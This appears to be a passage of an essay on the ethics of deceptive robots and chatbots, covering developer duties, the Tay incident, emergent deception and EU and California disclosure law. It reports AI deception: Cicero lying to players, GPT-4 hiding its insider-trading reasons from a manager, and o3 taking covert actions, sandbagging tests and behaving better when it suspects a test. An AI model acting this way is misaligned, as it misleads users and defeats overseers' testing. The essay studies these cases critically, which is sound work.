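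Danaher thinks the justification a deception needs depends on what it is about. He would hold a robot's lie about the outside world to the same standard as a person's. He mostly doesn't regard a robot's displays of feeling as deception, so they would seldom need justification. He is strictest about robots that hide a capacity they have, especially robots that companies sell as friends or carers. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's idea of a "thick" relation, such as friendship or family, which rests on shared history and carries duties of loyalty. If a companion robot builds such a relation and secretly records its owner for someone else, Danaher calls this a betrayal that a general appeal to the greater good does not easily excuse.

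This is a useful addition to the default prohibition, which does not rank deceptions by seriousness. In the dementia home, a camera hidden behind a robot's kind face would need a much stronger defence than the face itself. The public may agree. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a study in which nearly 500 people judged robots that deceived others in medical, cleaning and retail settings. They disapproved most of hidden capacities, such as a cleaning robot's secret filming, and were more favourable towards a lie that spared a patient emotional pain. According to Johansen, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, 80.1% also blamed the house owner or the programmer for the secret filming. This supports Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's focus on the people behind the machine, though it only shows what people think, and they may be wrong.

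Babel and colleagues come closest to saying how much benefit justifies a deception, using the four levels of human-like design described earlier. They think Level 1, where a system has human features but keeps saying that it is a machine, should be standard for most applications. They think Level 2, where it implies purposes of its own, needs a strong reason, such as helping a child learn to read. Even then, someone must decide when to tell the child the truth, and they call this the "Santa Claus AI" problem. They reserve Level 3, where a system claims feelings or a lasting self, for rare life-or-death cases, such as a machine that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die" while human help is on its way.

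They also want explicit consent at every level, from the user or a guardian. They suggest seeking it through a conversation about examples and risks, since people accept user agreements without reading them. Someone in a suicidal crisis can't sensibly have that conversation, so consent would have to come beforehand, and many of the people who most need help will never have consented.

Developers will be tempted to go beyond the level they need, because emotional claims are persuasive. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot was significantly more persuasive when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. A developer who measured only persuasion would therefore choose the claim about happiness, even though it is false.

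Their scale gives a clearer answer than the 2015 rule for the dementia home. Calming a patient is not usually a matter of life and death, so the robots should not claim human feelings, even with a guardian's consent. The scale is less sensible for trivial cases, because the vacuum cleaner that says it loves to vacuum would need a life-or-death reason for a joke. Babel and colleagues say they don't mean their framework to be prescriptive. It would work best as a guide to how strong a developer's justification should be, with the likely harm to the user also considered.

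None of these approaches deals fully with a robot that makes up its own lies. Cox and colleagues note that a therapeutic lie may become less effective with repetition, so a robot carer might need to keep inventing new ones. It would also have to judge which patients were ready to hear the truth. A developer can't justify a lie that doesn't exist yet, and can at most justify limits on the robot's lies. For example, the developer might let the robot go along with a patient's belief that her husband is alive, but never let it lie about her medicine. Someone would then have to check what the robot told her.

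## What developers must do before and after release

Checking what a robot has told people is work for after release, and Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf expect developers to do it. They also give developers several earlier duties. They never put them all in one list, but a developer would meet them in roughly this order:

1. Justify every planned deception. The 2015 paper, as Wolf and colleagues quote it, wants a "case-by-case analysis" before a developer makes an exception to the default prohibition.
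2. Prefer predictable agents. In 2011, Grodzinsky and colleagues wrote that they would like agents to be "boringly predictable". They thought public safety should lead developers to restrict self-modifying code in almost all situations, and to limit the use of neural networks.
3. Tell users that the device is a machine. In 2012, Miller and colleagues said that users of a convincingly human robot must be "told again and again".
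4. Expect learning software to misbehave, and monitor it from its first hours in public. This duty comes from the 2017 paper on Microsoft's chatbot Tay.
5. Share responsibility with the other people who put the agent to work. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, include its buyers, the people who train it and anyone who deploys it.

The 2011 demand for predictable agents has aged worst, because today's chatbots all run on neural networks and a developer who followed it strictly could hardly build one. But the reasoning behind it is still useful. Grodzinsky and colleagues pointed out that software can change far faster than a person, so a user's good experience with an agent last month may be a poor guide to how it behaves today. They asked whether developers should tell users about such changes, and when an agent has changed so much that users should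 stop relying on its record. This problem arises in companion apps whenever a company replaces the model behind a familiar name and voice, and telling users would cost the company very little.

### Accountability and responsibility

Floridi holds that a machine can be accountable for harm it causes but not responsible, because responsibility also requires intentions that make praise or blame appropriate. Oedipus caused his father's death but had tried to avoid killing him, so Floridi considers him accountable but not responsible. Similarly, a rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, but the dog treats the search as a game.

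If an email filter deletes an important message, engineers can repair or remove the filter, but there is no point in blaming it. The 2008 paper rejects one misuse of this distinction, in which a developer disowns harm because the software caused it after changing its own program. The paper compares what a user can see with what a designer can see, in response to an argument by Floridi and J. W. Sanders that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

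Menace, one of Floridi's examples, shows the difference. It is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the beads in a box represent the available moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, removes beads after a loss and adds them after a win. To an opponent who plays many games, Menace seems to change how it plays, but someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the rule for drawing, adding and removing beads stays the same.

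Grodzinsky and colleagues describe an artificial agent as running on a table that it may or may not be able to modify. If it can't modify the table, they hold the designer fully responsible for what it does. Even if it can rewrite the whole table, they say the designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

Looking inside software is less informative today, because an engineer can't tell what a large neural network will do next by reading the billions of numbers in it. But somebody still chose to release the network. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that if people release agents for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, it will be because they decided to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without the practices that assign responsibility.

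When responsibility is shared, each party can wait for another to act. The 2008 paper, in the passage that Wolf and colleagues quote, describes not knowing how an agent will eventually behave as a lapse that all parties share, but it doesn't divide the work among them. A reasonable approach is to ask who could have noticed a problem and fixed it. For a clinic's automated booking line, the company that trained the voice should know how it answers when someone asks if it is human, and the clinic should know that many of its callers are elderly and confused.

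### Tay as an audit

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and pick up habits of speech from the people it talked to. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic tweets, and Microsoft shut it down.

Microsoft had prepared a fair amount before releasing Tay. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft research executive Peter Lee wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. But Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make conversations with Tay "a positive experience". Testers with that aim might not try very hard to make the bot say something vile, although Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse.

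Wolf and colleagues think Microsoft broke the 2011 rule before anyone attacked Tay. The company released learning software without a clear idea of how it might develop, which they call "ethically unacceptable and reckless".

They also accuse Microsoft of an implicit deception. Tay's account said it belonged to a bot, but users had to make an effort to find this text, while the profile picture of a young white woman appeared beside every tweet. The header image also contained hints of faces. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* similarly describes a bot meant to mimic a young, good-natured American woman.

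This is their weaker charge. They say only that Microsoft attempted a deception, whereas the 2015 definition counts only successful ones. They also don't identify anyone who took Tay for a person. The attackers presumably knew it was software, since they exploited the way it responded. Natale's term "banal" deception, from *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, fits better. It refers to deceptive mechanisms that are so much a part of a medium that people no longer recognise them as deceptive. Tay's portrait may have encouraged people to treat the bot socially without convincing anyone it was human. Microsoft should still have had to justify the portrait under the 2015 rule, but a bigger bot label wouldn't have prevented the abusive tweets.

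The charge of poor monitoring is much stronger. Microsoft blamed Tay's behavior on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, admitted "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. The BBC's Dave Lee noted in *Tay* that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was. Wolf and colleagues reply that learning software always has vulnerabilities of this sort, so its developers should expect them.

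However quickly Microsoft acted, Wolf and colleagues argue that it did so only after the damage, and that it is unclear whether it was responding to the tweets or to the public's complaints about them. They consider human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum and say it would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive tweets. That would be true only if staff had approved each tweet before Tay posted it, which is difficult for a bot that chats with a large audience in real time. Microsoft could have made this manageable by admitting a few hundred people at first.

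Microsoft's best defence is that nobody can predict every misuse in a laboratory. Lee wrote that developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". The argument has some merit, because recruited volunteers tend to behave better than anonymous strangers. Wolf and colleagues respond that an experiment needs controlled conditions and people who have agreed to take part. They think a university's ethics board would probably have objected to Microsoft's.

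Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf offer Candid as a better model. Candid was a social media platform whose learning software rated users' posts and held back the most negative ones. The software learned from real conversations but published nothing of its own, so a mistake affected only the person whose post it blocked. Candid shows that a company can study how people talk without releasing a bot, but it doesn't show how to teach a bot to reply, which was what Microsoft wanted from Tay. Microsoft could have done that more safely by paying people to attack Tay in private. It may not have been able to predict the exact attack, but it could have predicted that strangers on Twitter would try to make a chatbot say terrible things.

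Microsoft had promised to bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious users. But on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released the bot again during testing, and Tay posted tweets about drugs. An auditor should therefore check whether a test version can reach the public account.

Wolf and colleagues end with four demands for software that learns from the public. Developers should control what it learns from at the start, test and filter it more heavily than ordinary software and wait longer before releasing it, and be frank about what they don't know. Regulation should also improve, and include something like the boards that review research on human subjects. Wolf and colleagues argue for such boards by citing a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver who died had chosen to use the system, but the driver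 of the truck he hit had not agreed to take part in any experiment, and neither had the people who came across Tay's tweets.

### Reminders that people stop noticing

Miller and colleagues require repeated reminders but concede that reminders "may not register". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because reminders are only a means of meeting their condition for building a robot that passes as human, which is that users "can somehow be made aware" of what it is. A developer who displays a notice every ten minutes has not met the condition if users have learned to ignore it.

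The developer therefore has to find out whether the reminders work. It would be better to look at users' decisions than only to ask them whether they are talking to a machine. For example, some users might turn down an evening with friends so that the companion app won't feel lonely. If users who have just seen a reminder do this as often as users who saw none, the developer needs a different design.

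The timing of reminders that an agent is software probably matters more than their frequency. A reminder is most useful just before a decision that depends on that fact, such as sending money or relying on the agent for comfort in an emergency. Tay's account also shows why developers should compare the reminders with the cues that make an agent seem human. Readers saw a young woman's face with every tweet, but they saw the word "bot" only if they looked for it. If an app's messages all use "I" and "I feel", a daily line of small print will do little to counteract them. Removing some of the human cues may work better than adding more notices.

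For some products, no reminder will work. Miller and colleagues' reasoning implies that the developer should not make such a product humanlike unless it qualifies for one of their exceptions, such as entertainment.

### Deceptions that nobody planned

The 2015 duty applies to deceptions that developers "plan to implement". It doesn't directly cover software that learns to deceive by itself, which developers have known about for years. Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, deceived other players several times, although its developers had tried to make it honest. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* recounts that Meta's research article flagged none of these deceptions and that outside researchers reported them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes a simulation in which the language model GPT-4, working as a stock trader, acted on an insider tip and then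 hid its real reasons from its manager, though nobody had told it to deceive.

Wolf and colleagues would answer that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". A report that OpenAI published with the evaluator Apollo Research in September 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, is a good test of how far this principle applies. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 simulated environments. They then trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about a written set of rules against deception before it acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's reasoning often showed that it suspected a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model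 thinks nobody is testing it.

Under this principle, a developer who has published such results can't claim to be surprised when a model deceives a customer, and a developer who failed to check for deception is also at fault. This improves on the 2015 rule because it makes developers answerable for deceptions they didn't choose.

The principle is less helpful to a developer who has looked carefully and still doesn't know. Blaming people for ignorance makes most sense when they could have found out, which is difficult when a model behaves better under test. The principle also doesn't say what rate of deception is low enough for release. Wolf and colleagues call unpredictable software "dangerous by design" and would keep it away from the public until developers have thoroughly tested it in a controlled environment. Taken strictly, this might keep every current chatbot off the market. A more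 workable rule would let developers release such software but limit what it can do without human approval, with stricter limits for less predictable software. Developers would also have to publish what their tests couldn't establish, which fits Wolf and colleagues' demand for frankness.

The default prohibition can cover part of the remaining gap. Once a developer discovers that a model tells users a particular kind of lie, releasing the model unchanged is a choice, even if the developer didn't plan the lie. From then on, the developer should have to justify the lie just like a deception they had programmed.

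Modern chatbots also differ from Tay in a way that Wolf and colleagues didn't anticipate in 2017. They define learning software as software that keeps changing in use, but companies usually train a language model first and then keep its parameters fixed while people use it. Such a model may fall outside the definition. The extra duties should still apply to it, because Wolf and colleagues justify them on the grounds that nobody on the development team understands the software well enough to predict its behaviour or explain its errors. That is just as true of a model that did its learning before release.

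### What the law requires

Since Grodzinsky and colleagues called for a policy framework in 2015, the European Union and California have adopted rules, but these are mostly about disclosure.

Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* identifies four separate obligations in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The one closest to Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's concerns requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people to tell those people they are dealing with AI. This notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers don't have to give it where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems authorised by law for fighting crime are exempt. The other obligations concern synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by their biometric data.

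These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system counts as high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. It did give providers of generative systems already on the market extra time, until 2 December 2026, to mark synthetic content, as EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* notes.

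The European rule requires only one notice at the start, which falls well short of "again and again". But Article 50 is stricter than the 2012 paper in another respect, because it has no exception for deceptions that benefit the person deceived. A care home in the EU probably couldn't lawfully use robots that let patients with dementia believe they were human, however much that belief calmed them.

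California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly notify users that it isn't one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

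This is the closest either law comes to the reminders Miller and colleagues wanted, but adults get no periodic reminders. A child who talks to a companion for two hours every evening may never see one either, even after a year of growing attached to the companion. The law also doesn't require operators to show that the reminders affect what children believe or do.

Neither law requires a developer to justify a deception. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator has to prove the distortion and the actual or likely harm, whereas the 2015 rule puts the burden of proof on the developer.

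A guideline on affective systems, which detect or express emotion, comes much closer to their rule. *When, if ever, and under which circumstances* says the designer must give a reasonable justification for any deception, and an outside body such as a regulator should certify it. Certification improves on the 2015 rule as quoted, which doesn't specify who judges the developer's case. But a guideline isn't binding, and neither law's disclosure rules would require a company that tells an adult once that its companion is software to explain why the companion then says every evening that it missed her.
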